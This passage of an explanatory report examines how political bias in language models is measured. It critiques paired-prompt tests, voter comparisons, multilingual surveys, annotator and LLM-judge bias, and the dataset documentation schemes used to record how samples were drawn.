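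Pairing every template with every issue also removes any link between the issues people ask about and the kind of text they want. If users mostly request essays about capitalism and poems about Donald Trump, the benchmark still contains as many poems about capitalism as about any other issue. This makes issues easy to compare, but an average over the whole benchmark does not describe what users receive.

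### Issue bias and partisan bias

Röttger and colleagues define issue bias as a consistent tendency to express one stance on an issue. They do not always consider it a fault. For example, 25 of their issues concern crime or hateful ideology, and almost everyone would want a model to condemn domestic violence. Partisan bias concerns how a model's stances relate to particular parties' positions, so measuring it requires outside information about those positions.

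Röttger and colleagues took voters' positions from iSideWith.com, a website where millions of volunteers answer political questions. Its questions matched only 20 of the 212 issues. For each of those 20, they subtracted the share of a party's voters who opposed the proposal from the share who supported it, and did the same with the models' answers. The results run from −1 for complete opposition to +1 for complete support.

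In one study, the largest model from each of four families had an average distance of 0.27 to 0.29 from Democratic voters and 0.77 to 0.81 from Republican voters. The models were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues.

No single issue can account for this average gap of about 0.5. Even if one of the 20 issues had the largest possible difference, which is 2, removing it would leave an average gap of about 0.4. A different set of 20 could still give a different result, and Röttger and colleagues say it is unclear whether their set represents American politics.

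The distances also lack a neutral reference point. On same-sex marriage, Democratic voters scored +0.96 and Republicans −0.24. A model that always gave balanced answers would score 0, which is four times as far from the Democrats as from the Republicans. On the death penalty, Democratic voters were almost evenly divided, at −0.04, so this model would nearly match them. Its average distance from each party would therefore depend on which issues were included.

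The actual models strongly supported same-sex marriage, at +0.91 to +0.95, and scored about −0.5 on the death penalty. On 10 of the 20 issues, they were more extreme than either party's voters. Calculating the average distances for an imaginary balanced model, which requires only the voter figures, would show how much of the 0.5 gap comes from the actual models' stances.

### Pairs of opposing requests

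Laboratories have tried to avoid an unbalanced list of issues by giving each side its own version of every request. Anthropic introduced such a test for its Claude models in November 2025 and published it for other developers to use. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, the test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other to argue that the Act weakens it. A model counts as even-handed on a pair if its two answers are comparable in detail and engagement. The test measures refusals and mentions of opposing views separately.

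Anthropic itself chose the pairs in its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, building them from topics and from tasks that represent common ways users might ask Claude for help. The two sides of the healthcare pair are closely matched because they concern the same law and differ only in the conclusion. But the evidence for two conclusions is rarely equally strong, and a model that makes equally detailed cases for both will score well even on a question where research clearly favours one answer.

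The first results, in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two Claude models at 95%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October 2026, Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from an automated news site, found that none of five Anthropic pages gave the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run.

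If the October run used all 1,350 pairs, random error is too small to explain a rise from 95% to 99%. The newer models are probably more even-handed on these pairs. But Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, and the pairs have been public since 2025, so the score may overstate how even-handed the models are on unpublished requests.

The grader affects the score too. Anthropic originally used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and repeated the test with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs that Claude rejected because one answer merely noted that the issue was complex, or because one side received a noticeably better argument.

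In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a different set of prompt pairs. They chose 50 pairs of subjects by hand, each with one they considered left-coded and one they considered right-coded. They then combined each pair with five templates, such as "Argue that {entity} is {valence}", and four words (good, bad, right and wrong) to make 1,000 prompt pairs.

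Many of these pairs are less closely matched than the one on healthcare. The pairs include Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, but also Islam and Christianity, empathy and logic, and the grocery chain Whole Foods and the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. Affirmative action is a policy, while its counterpart, meritocracy, is an ideal that many supporters of affirmative action share. The left-coded counterpart of "rugged individualism" is "systemic racism", which the left condemns. A model that praises individualism and refuses to praise racism would therefore seem to treat the two sides unequally. One such pair hardly changes an average over 50, but many of the others are also mismatched to some degree. Named people make up 18 of the 50 pairs, so a model's reactions to individuals also strongly affect the average.

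A judge model, GPT-5.5, produced two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, it compared the two answers in each pair for differences in framing, such as extra caveats for one side. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rated each answer separately, and Phan and colleagues averaged the ratings. Despite its name, the second score measures average helpfulness, not consistency. If partial help counts as half, a model that fully helps one side and partially helps the other scores 75%, the same as a model that gives each side full help half the time and partial help otherwise. Neither score shows which side a model favours.

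Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's pairs, which allows a comparison of the same models on two lists.

| Model | Even-handedness, Anthropic's pairs | Helpfulness, Phan's pairs | Sentiment, Phan's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 73% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 64% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 79% | 33% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 72% | 25% |

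Claude Opus 4.7 is 37 points ahead of Grok 4.3 in the first column and 7 points behind it in the second. The two tests use different pairs, templates and definitions of a good answer, so the table cannot show how much of the change comes from the choice of issues. It does show that a ranking from one paired test may not hold in another. Opus 4.7 also scored five points lower on Anthropic's pairs here than in Anthropic's own report, possibly because the judge was different.

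Instructions to the model can raise one score and lower another. When Phan and colleagues added the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on Claude.ai, Opus 4.7's Sentiment Consistency rose from 39% to 51%, but its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64% to 52%. The average barely changed, so whether the instructions improved the model depends on how much weight each score deserves.

The study mainly aimed to reduce these differences through training. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts derived from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Its Sentiment Consistency rose from 21% to 62% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 52% to 95%. Half of the training prompts asked the model to say how good or bad something was, as does one of the five test templates. The result on Anthropic's pairs is more convincing because they use quite different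 templates. The model's score on them rose from 82% to 98%, so the improvement was not limited to the wording it had trained on.

OpenAI's 2025 evaluation instead rates single answers on several forms of bias and, as Phan and colleagues note, does not measure whether a model helps both sides of a pair equally. This avoids having to find an equivalent for every subject, but the grader must then judge what an unbiased answer looks like without a counterpart to compare it with.

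OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes its prompts as a "representative" set. OpenAI built the set to reflect the variety of subjects people raise with ChatGPT, including both explicit policy questions and everyday social and cultural ones. Even a set that covers every kind of request can give rare ones far more weight than they have in use, so variety alone does not make the average score representative of users' experience.

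### Which requests a score describes

To judge whether a set of prompts is representative, researchers need to know what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on an analysis of 250,000 conversations in one week. About 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, people asked whom or what to vote for, which is at most some 25 conversations in the sample. People more often asked for information, such as where candidates stood on an issue.

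By these figures, requests to argue one side are probably much more common in paired tests than in ordinary use. Phan's prompts are especially unusual, since one template ends with "Don't hold back!" IssueBench covers only help with writing, and suggests extending the test to requests for information. A high score on any of these tests shows how a model handles the test's own requests, and may be a poor guide to how it would answer a voter who asks what a candidate thinks about hospital funding.

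The mix of requests also changes over time. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. So election questions rose from about 9% of political conversations in the October sample to at least half.

Suppose a model gives uneven answers to 1% of other political requests and 5% of election requests. With the October mix, about 1.4% of its political answers would be uneven (0.91 × 1% + 0.09 × 5%). With equal numbers of each, as on Election Day, 3% would be uneven. The rate would more than double even though the model's behaviour stayed the same.

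Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in less prominent contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. Phan's list is full of famous politicians and national controversies, which are poor substitutes for these contests. A model that has learned to treat Obama and Reagan alike may still describe two little-known candidates for a county court differently, because it relies on the little it can find about each. Testing this would require pairs of local candidates and the two sides of actual ballot measures.

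## Countries, languages and annotators

Tests built from pairs of opposing requests divide politics into left and right, usually as Americans define them. In other countries, "left" and "right" can describe quite different people.

### "Left" and "right" in different countries

In the United States, defending tax-funded health care for everyone marks a speaker as left-wing. In Britain, Conservatives defend it too, because the National Health Service has cross-party support. A classifier trained on labeled speeches from Congress could place a British Conservative on the left. The word "liberal" is even less reliable, since Australia's Liberal Party is the main party of the right. Poland's Law and Justice party opposes abortion and introduced generous child benefits, so it is right-wing on social policy and fairly left-wing on economic policy.

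Many people also reject the labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 people from five countries chose between a language model's answers. The annotators also gave their political orientation on a scale from "very left-leaning" to "very right-leaning", with separate options for "I don't think of myself in this way" and for preferring not to say.

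| Country | Annotators | Left | Centre | Right | Prefer not to say | Don't think of themselves this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 531 | 27.3% | 14.9% | 8.9% | 18.3% | 30.7% |
| France | 505 | 25.5% | 16.4% | 16.0% | 12.5% | 29.5% |
| India | 1,192 | 18.3% | 26.8% | 17.6% | 10.8% | 26.6% |
| United States | 672 | 32.8% | 24.6% | 16.8% | 7.9% | 18.0% |
| Brazil | 703 | 36.3% | 15.9% | 20.1% | 12.1% | 15.6% |

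The 14-point difference between France and Brazil is far too large to be random error, but it describes these annotators, not the two countries' populations. A data-labelling company hired them, and they all needed basic English to read the instructions. Half of the French annotators had at least some postgraduate education. The figures in the table don't come from the nationally representative survey of 15,000 people that Zhang and colleagues also ran. When they selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, the shares were 31% in France and 17% in Brazil, so those three characteristics don't explain the difference, but education might.

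In this dataset, 42% of French annotators and 49% of Italian annotators have no usable left-right label, compared with 26% of American annotators. A comparison of left- and right-leaning annotators therefore covers a smaller and probably more political part of the sample in France and Italy than in the United States.

People from different countries can agree more easily on whether a sentence supports a specific policy, such as a tax, than on whether it is left-wing. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) trained models towards the left or right using sentences from party programmes in seven English-speaking countries. Two annotators, one German and one Italian, matched the sentences to policy issues from smartvote, a Swiss voting guide. But a list of issues made for Swiss voters can omit ones that divide South Africans or Canadians, and somebody still has to decide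 which answer counts as left.

### Forced choices about American and Indian politics

In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) extended tests of party bias to India. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, pairs of English sentences that differed only in the name of a politician or party, and asked which sentence was more logically plausible. One set of prompts used ordinary descriptions, such as "administrative prowess" and "policy blunders". The other used extreme ones, such as single-handedly preventing a national catastrophe or carrying out ethnic cleansing. Each set had 440 prompts, giving 5,280 results across the six models, each based on three runs.

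Kumar and colleagues report bias rates of 91.6 to 100% across the twelve combinations of model and prompt set. Their formula counts a result as biased if the model names either of the two options in each of the three runs, and as unbiased if it refuses at least once. The rate therefore measures how often a model answers the question, and a program that chose names at random would score 100%.

Two other results follow from the same rule. Half of the prompts are positive, so any model that answers all of them has its biased answers split evenly between positive and negative prompts. Several models had exactly this split, which Kumar and colleagues interpret as a sign of systematic bias. The rates were also slightly higher for ordinary descriptions than for extreme ones. This may be because models are more likely to refuse a question about ethnic cleansing than one about administrative skill,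 which is a simpler explanation than Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that safety training works poorly on natural questions.

The direction of the answers is better evidence. Models chose Democrats for positive descriptions 600 times and Republicans 48 times, and negative descriptions showed a similar imbalance in the opposite direction. A forced choice cannot create this pattern by itself, because a model without a preference would choose each party about equally often, but it can exaggerate a weak preference. If a model gives the Democratic option a probability of 52% on every prompt and always outputs the more likely answer, it will choose the Democrats every time.

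Kumar and colleagues present these totals as results for the parties, but most of the choices counted probably come from prompts about leaders. Three Democratic and three Republican presidents form nine pairs, and 24 descriptions per pair make 216 prompts per set, compared with 20 about the parties. (The same reasoning gives 204 prompts for India, which brings the total to exactly 440.) Across both sets and all six models, the party prompts could produce only 120 positive choices, far fewer than 648.

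The choice of presidents matters a great deal. Joe Biden, Barack Obama and John F. Kennedy represent the Democrats, while Donald Trump, Richard Nixon and George W. Bush represent the Republicans. The descriptions include "multiple legal indictments" and "involvement in political scandals". Picking Trump over Obama for the first, or Nixon over Kennedy for the second, may simply reflect actual events. The gap would probably be smaller if Dwight Eisenhower replaced Nixon.

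The Indian prompts compare Congress prime ministers with other prime ministers, and three parties with one another, so they don't contrast left with right. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, received both the most positive and the most negative associations among the extreme descriptions. A model that tends to pick the most familiar name would produce this result even without a bias for or against the party. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Western training data explains why the American results were more lopsided, but the two countries' prompts differ too much to test that.

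### A balanced list of politicians

With only six American leaders, one unusual name can noticeably change the result. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, used 984 politicians from many countries instead. They built the list as follows:

1. Find the politicians whom articles in CC-News, a large news collection, mention most often.
2. Look up each politician's most recent party in Wikidata, a free online database, and use Wikidata and ParlGov, a database of parties and governments, to place the party on a seven-step scale from far left to far right.
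3. If a party has several labels, average them.
4. Oversample politicians from scarce alignments, undersample those from common ones, and take a fixed number per country.

The third step can misplace the parties that fit the left-right scale worst. If a database lists a party as left-wing for its economic policy and right-wing for its nationalism, averaging the two labels puts it in the centre. Elbouanani and colleagues define the centre as pragmatic and inclined to compromise, which may not describe either the party's economic policy or its nationalism.

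To test for bias, the researchers inserted each of 984 names into about 4,000 sentences written by GPT-5.1. In one, a politician receives money from the car industry and then introduces a law that favours it. Sixteen open models labelled the sentences for sentiment, leadership, misconduct or the intent behind a policy. The label should not depend on the name. For each sentence, the researchers subtracted the average score across all names from each name's score and divided the result by the standard deviation.

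Politicians from the left, centre-left and centre averaged +0.040, and those from the right and far right averaged −0.052. On a typical sentence, this difference of 0.092 is less than a tenth of the spread among names. But it is large compared with the differences between politicians' overall averages (a standardised effect of 0.96), because averaging over thousands of sentences removes most of the noise. The pattern is therefore consistent, but it would rarely determine the label of a single sentence.

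Elbouanani and colleagues could not balance gender. Their table lists 197 women, who averaged +0.075, and 784 men, who averaged −0.019. Women make up 23% of the left-to-centre group and 13% of the right and far right, so gender could contribute to the gap between alignments. Its contribution is roughly the difference in shares times the difference in scores, 0.11 × 0.094, or 0.01, which is only about a ninth of the 0.092 gap.

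Fame may matter more, because oversampling a scarce political alignment means including politicians who are mentioned less often and whom the models may hardly recognise. Names can also be ambiguous. The audit includes a Viola Davis, presumably the Georgia state legislator, but a model given only the name is more likely to associate it with the actress.

The balanced list does not match any real population. It over-represents small countries and rare alignments relative to the world's politicians, and it does not reflect whom people ask chatbots about, which is mostly politicians from their own country. Equal groups are useful for comparing alignments because each group has enough names to average, but they are a poor basis for an overall average or for the zero point. Since each score is relative to the list, adding more far-right politicians would lower the average and make everyone else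 look more favoured.

The result also depends on the task. Far-right politicians scored −0.131 on policy intent, where "populism" was one of the less favourable labels, but slightly above the others on leadership. A test that used only the leadership task would have shown a small bias in their favour.

### What translation changes

Elbouanani and colleagues also ran the test in Russian and Chinese, using machine translations that native speakers checked. The direction of the bias stayed the same, but the average magnitude of the scores was 0.203 in English and less than 0.09 in the other two languages. The models were also less accurate in Russian and Chinese. They may be less biased in those languages, or they may recognise fewer of the names in another script. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the translation, since political terms have different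 connotations in different languages.

Lerner and Yvon found that machine translation quality was lower for some parties than for others, so one party's speeches may be harder to classify in a translated dataset merely because their translations are worse.

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, reduced this problem by using questions that human translators had prepared for the European Values Study, a long-running survey. They put 24 questions in eight languages to the seven most consistent of more than thirty open models. For each question, they tried all 120 orders of the five answers, three ways of ending the prompt, and both letters and numbers as option labels. This gave 5,760 answers per model and question across the eight languages.

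Labat and colleagues then measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one feature of the prompt reduces uncertainty about the answer. Knowing the language reduced uncertainty by 0.19 to 0.35 bits on average, or between about a sixth and a third of the total. The raw figures for answer order were similar, but they were inflated because each of the 120 orders had only 48 answers. Small samples inflate party differences in phrase counts in the same way. After they normalised for this, language mattered more than order in all seven models.

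The effect was concentrated in certain questions. In every language, the models nearly always rejected the idea that employers should prefer men when jobs are scarce, and nearly always agreed that same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples. Their answers to questions about work and family differed between languages. Llama-3.1-70B's most common response to the statement that work should always come before spare time was agreement in two languages, disagreement in three and neutrality in the other three. Whether a model's values seem to vary with language therefore depends on which questions it is asked.

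Even with these translations, researchers can't tell whether the model expresses different values in different languages or the questions differ slightly in meaning. The word for "duty" may be stronger in one language than in another. Researchers could check this by having two translators independently translate the same question into Czech. If the model's answers to the two Czech versions differ as much as its answers to the Czech and French versions, the wording is the more likely cause.

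"Yes" and "no" can mean different things across languages when they answer a negative question. An English speaker who opposes a tax says "no" when asked "Don't you support the tax?" A Japanese speaker with the same opinion would normally say "yes", meaning "that's right, I don't". A script that counts every "yes" as support would record the Japanese speaker as a supporter. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) applies linguists' work on such answers to testing multilingual models.

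A change in the quality of an answer can also look like a change in stance. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of 21 models to 60 everyday prompts. Nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, but some models moved towards tradition and economic security in Hindi. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote an essay in English that mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity, but a plain list of advantages in Hindi, such as free access and saving time. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a change in values. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that probably writes Hindi less well than English, and a simpler text has less room for topics like inclusivity.

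### How annotators' politics enter the labels

Annotators' own politics also affect how they label texts. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) cites experiments in which annotators' ideology and political knowledge interfered with their judgement of a text's stance. In a 2022 study of toxicity labels, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, but more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

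In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale, using randomly assigned definitions. Annotators' political orientation had an effect of at most 0.10 points in either direction. The definition mattered more, with differences of up to 0.84 points for biased language but only 0.19 for political bias.

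This result is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Orientation was measured on an eight-point scale, so if the limit of 0.10 applies to each step, the most liberal and most conservative annotators could still differ by 0.7 points, far more than the effect of the definition on ratings of political bias. Opposite reactions can also cancel out, because the articles came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. If liberals see more bias in right-wing articles and conservatives see more in left-wing ones, orientation will have little effect on the average over all articles, even if the two groups disagree strongly about each one.

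According to *EVINCE* (2024), which reuses data from an earlier study by Ceren Budak and colleagues, Republican annotators in that study often saw news about Republican scandals as negatively biased, while Democrats saw the same coverage as neutral.

Such disagreement biases the labels when the annotators are politically unbalanced, as they often are. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) reports that the annotators of one dataset on media bias were 44.3% left-leaning, 29.1% centrist and 26.7% right-leaning. In a dataset on global warming, 46% were Democrats and 21% Republicans.

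Suppose that annotators with the first mix rate two equally slanted articles, one about a Republican scandal and one about a Democratic scandal. People whose own side is under attack give 5 for bias, centrists give 3 and the other side gives 2. The averages are

- Republican scandal: 0.443 × 2 + 0.291 × 3 + 0.267 × 5 = 3.1
- Democratic scandal: 0.443 × 5 + 0.291 × 3 + 0.267 × 2 = 3.6

The half-point difference comes entirely from the mix of annotators. If a model rated both articles 3.35, it would seem to overstate the bias against Republicans and understate the bias against Democrats.

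Averaging annotators' ratings works well when they broadly agree on what they are looking for and make independent mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel. It hides real disagreement when ratings differ systematically between groups of annotators. An article that everyone rates 3 or 4 can have the same average as one that half the annotators rate 1 and half rate 6, although nobody rated the second article close to that average. A majority vote discards even more information, since a 51 to 49 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

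Overall agreement statistics don't distinguish careless ratings from two camps that are each quite consistent, since either can produce low agreement. In Wessel and colleagues' data, agreement among people with the same definition was 0.56 for political bias and below 0.2 for the other three kinds, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To find out what explains low agreement, a researcher has to compare agreement within political groups with agreement between them, which requires each annotator's individual ratings and political orientation.

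### Language models as judges

Many evaluations now replace annotators with a language model. Wessel and colleagues gave the same articles and definitions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models. Changing the definition of political bias moved the models' average ratings by 0.37 to 0.76 points, two to four times as much as it moved people's. Two evaluations that use a model to score "political bias" can therefore disagree because their instructions define it differently.

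Elbouanani and colleagues' audit is also evidence about models used as judges, which do a similar task. The audited models labelled sentences for sentiment or misconduct, and their labels were on average slightly less favourable when the sentence named a right-wing politician. A judge with this tendency would mark down praise of such a politician whether or not it was accurate. Swapping the names in the answers and grading them again would reveal the tendency.

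Asking the same judge many times reduces random variation but leaves its political lean unchanged. Using judges from several companies reduces the lean only if their leans differ. The audit's sixteen models, from companies in the United States, China, Canada and France, leaned in the same direction.

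## Recording how a dataset was drawn

Readers can spot a politically unbalanced group of annotators only if the dataset's creators recorded the annotators' politics. Most other sampling problems are just as hard to see afterwards, because a finished dataset contains no sign of the texts that never got in. To judge a sample of political texts, a reader needs

- the target population, because the same posts can be a good sample of what senators write and a poor one of what Americans write
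- the sampling frame, such as a list of accounts and its date
- the full query, with every keyword and filter
- the dates when people wrote the texts and when researchers collected them, since authors and platforms delete posts in between
- each exclusion, with the number of texts it removed from each group
- the source of the labels
- the number of speakers in each group, and how much the busiest ones contributed
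- text length and topic by group.

The counts have to be separate for each group, because losing more texts from one group than another can by itself create a gap between parties. Reporting text length and topic by group lets a reader check whether differences in either one contribute to the gap.

### Three documentation schemes

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the best-known scheme in *Datasheets for Datasets*, basing it on the sheets that accompany electronic components. They ask creators whether a dataset is a sample from a larger set, how they drew the sample, and whether it represents that set. The questions apply to any data, including photographs and film ratings.

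Also in 2018, *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman) proposed a scheme for language data that records more about people. It covers the age, gender, native language and number of the speakers, similar details about annotators, and whether the language was scripted or spontaneous. From that last item, readers would learn that the Congressional Record includes prepared statements. The current version, which McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, has 17 elements, including keywords, filters and limitations. Neither version lists party or ideology among its suggested characteristics of speakers, so a data statement for a political dataset could follow every suggestion and still omit the number of speakers per party.

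In *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)*, Fröhling, Sen and colleagues (2023) present sheets designed for data from online platforms. The sheets combine questions from datasheets with the survey-error framework, which survey researchers developed to trace how a result can go wrong. The framework separates measurement errors, which arise between an idea such as "approves of the president" and the recorded answer, from representation errors, which arise between the target population and the people in the sample.

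One query can cause both measurement and representation errors, as Sen and colleagues show in their version of the framework for platforms. Suppose a researcher collects searches about the US president with the keyword "Trump". The query picks up searches about Melania Trump and trump cards and misses searches for "the president", which is a measurement error. If young people tend to use other names for him, the query also leaves out young people, which is a representation error. Researchers can filter out irrelevant texts later, but they have to repeat the collection to recover the missing ones.

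The table compares what the three schemes request.

| Information | Datasheets | Data statements (2024) | Total error sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | Purpose only | Purpose only | Yes |
| Sampling frame | The larger set | Source of the texts | The platform and its users |
| Query | Sampling strategy | Keywords and filters | Selection criteria and reasons |
| Dates | Writing and collection | Writing and collection | Collection |
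| Exclusions | Removed texts | Filters | Removed texts and users, with criteria |
| Speakers | Subgroups and their shares | Number and demographics | Known characteristics |
| Losses by party at each step | No | No | No |
| Length and topic by party | No | Topic overall | No |

Suppose researchers collect every post by members of Congress and use them to test how well a model recognises Americans' politics. In a datasheet, they could truthfully write that the dataset contains all the posts rather than a sample, without revealing the coverage error. A data statement would show that the speakers are a few hundred politicians, but readers would have to notice for themselves that this group differs from Americans as a whole. A total error sheet is the most likely to reveal the problem, because dataset creators have to name the target population and describe who uses the platform.

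Dataset creators can follow any of the three schemes without reporting that they lost more texts from some groups than from others. Fröhling and colleagues ask why creators excluded texts and by what criteria, so "we dropped posts under ten words" is a complete answer even if the rule mostly removed one party's posts. Creators also can't report selection they don't know about, such as Twitter's undisclosed choice of tweets for its filtered feed.

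### A completed record

The following record describes an invented dataset for testing whether models can identify a politician's party from a post about health policy.

- Target population: original posts about health policy by Republican and Democratic members of Congress on their official X accounts, 1 March to 31 May 2025.
- Sampling frame: official accounts of 268 Republicans and 254 Democrats, from a list dated 1 March 2025. Personal and campaign accounts are not included.
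- Query: 60 health-policy terms taken from the titles of bills (full list attached).
- Collection: 2 June 2025. Posts deleted before that date are missing, and their number is unknown.
- Labels: the author's party on 1 March 2025. Nobody checked whether a post expresses a partisan position.
- Speakers in the final sample: 212 Republicans and 241 Democrats. The busiest tenth wrote 40% of the Republican posts and 28% of the Democratic ones.
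- Median length: 24 words for Republicans, 38 for Democrats.
- Topics: Medicaid, 30% of Republican and 55% of Democratic posts; drug prices, 25% and 20%; other, 45% and 25%.
- Check of the query: among 500 randomly chosen posts per party that did not match the query, 10 Republican and 5 Democratic posts were about health policy.

| Step | Republican posts left | Lost | Democratic posts left | Lost |
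|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 60,000 | – | 80,000 | – |
| Remove reposts | 45,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Keep posts that match the query | 4,500 | 40,500 | 9,000 | 51,000 |
| Remove posts under ten words | 3,600 | 900 | 8,100 | 900 |
| Remove posts deleted by 1 September | 3,420 | 180 | 7,938 | 162 |
| Draw 2,000 per party at random | 2,000 | 1,420 | 2,000 | 5,938 |

Conclusions the data cannot support: *These posts cannot show how well a model recognises the politics of ordinary citizens, how it handles other subjects or kinds of text, or, from the overall party gap alone, whether it treats similar posts from the two parties differently.*

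The record lets a reader find problems that the 4,000 posts alone would not reveal. The rule against short posts removed 900 posts from each party, which was 20% of the Republican posts but only 10% of the Democratic ones. The query also missed a larger share of Republican posts about health policy. Among the posts it did not match, an estimated 2% of the 40,500 Republican ones (810) and 1% of the 51,000 Democratic ones (510) were about health policy. If every matching post was about health policy too, the query found 4,500 of 5,310 Republican posts on the subject (85%) and 9,000 of 9,510 Democratic ones (95%). These estimates are rough because they depend on only 10 Republican and 5 Democratic posts, so a careful researcher would read more before relying on the difference.

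The equal numbers in the last row are a design choice. Republicans wrote 30% of the posts eligible for the final draw, but their posts make up half of the sample. A model that is right for 70% of Republican posts and 90% of Democratic ones would be 80% accurate on the sample and 84% accurate across the eligible posts.

The closing statement about unsupported conclusions has a precedent in software engineering. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers who use convenience samples to discuss how far their conclusions generalise.

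### How complete the documentation is

Many datasets have hardly any documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 34.7% of 3,338 datasets had no README file, the usual place for a description. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) looked at 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing datasets and models, and found that only 10.2% had a language tag and 12.9% had a task tag.

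Popular datasets are more likely to be documented. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,433 Hugging Face dataset pages in which 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. But even the pages of popular datasets may not explain how the creators drew the sample. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four sites. They found that 95% described earlier uses of the data, but only 39% described sampling, cleaning or labelling, 19% gave the collection period and 2% named uses to avoid. Some of the missing details may be in research papers, which the study deliberately excluded.

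More recent audits suggest that dataset creators still describe their sources better than their target populations. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) examined papers, dataset pages and code repositories for 16 well-known resources, none of them specifically political. All 16 documented the sources of their content in a form that others could inspect. All 16 also mentioned whom or what the results were meant to describe, and nine mentioned the annotators, but none gave inspectable information about either.

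Failing to state the target population matters more when the sample isn't random. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. The size of a convenience sample is a poor guide to its error, so readers need to know how the creators chose the texts.

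Conferences can make documentation more common by requiring it. According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), the machine learning conference NeurIPS required structured metadata in 2025, while two similar conferences, ICML and ICLR, did not require datasheets and the main language-processing conferences only encouraged them. *Croissant Baker* (2026) found machine-readable metadata for 86% of the dataset and benchmark papers at NeurIPS 2025 (426 of 497). The share was lower for evaluation papers (75%, or 27 of 36) and for social and economic ones (67%, or 16 of 24). This metadata helps software find and load a dataset, but it can be valid without recording how many texts were excluded.

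The design of the documentation form also matters. Rondina and colleagues found links to papers or systems that used the data for 48 of the 50 datasets on two sites and for none on the other two. They attribute such differences to whether a site's form has a field for the information. A required table of losses by group would therefore probably improve documentation more than general advice to be transparent. None of these audits measured whether readers used the documentation.

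### When a record exposes people

A full record of a politician's posts reveals little that isn't already public, but a record of citizens' posts can expose private information. Gebru and colleagues list political opinions as sensitive data, alongside religious beliefs and health, and labeling citizens with a guessed party adds a sensitive detail they may never have shared. Removing names offers limited protection, because anyone can search for a quoted post online to look for its author.

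Bender and Friedman recognise that describing speakers can conflict with protecting them, especially in small groups, and suggest asking for permission. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend reporting demographics for the whole dataset rather than for each person, and using ranges when groups are small. They prefer estimates from studies of the larger population to guesses based on names when people haven't reported their own details. Such estimates protect individuals but can mislead readers of a political dataset, because a survey of a platform's users does not describe the few whose posts matched the dataset's search query.

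Readers can also use totals to work out numbers that a dataset's creators withheld. Suppose a dataset includes 40 people from one Ohio county, and the creators leave out the number of Republican women over 70 because it is small. If the other categories add up to 38, the missing number must be two. Merging age groups or counties avoids this. The table of losses needs only party totals, so it poses little risk in a large dataset.

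When researchers can share only the IDs of posts, users can withdraw a post from the dataset by deleting it, but these deletions cause the uneven losses that Elmas measured. Dataset creators can respect deletions and still document their effect by dating each release and reporting how many posts from each group have disappeared. They can also publish the record of how the dataset was drawn while limiting access to the texts to approved researchers.

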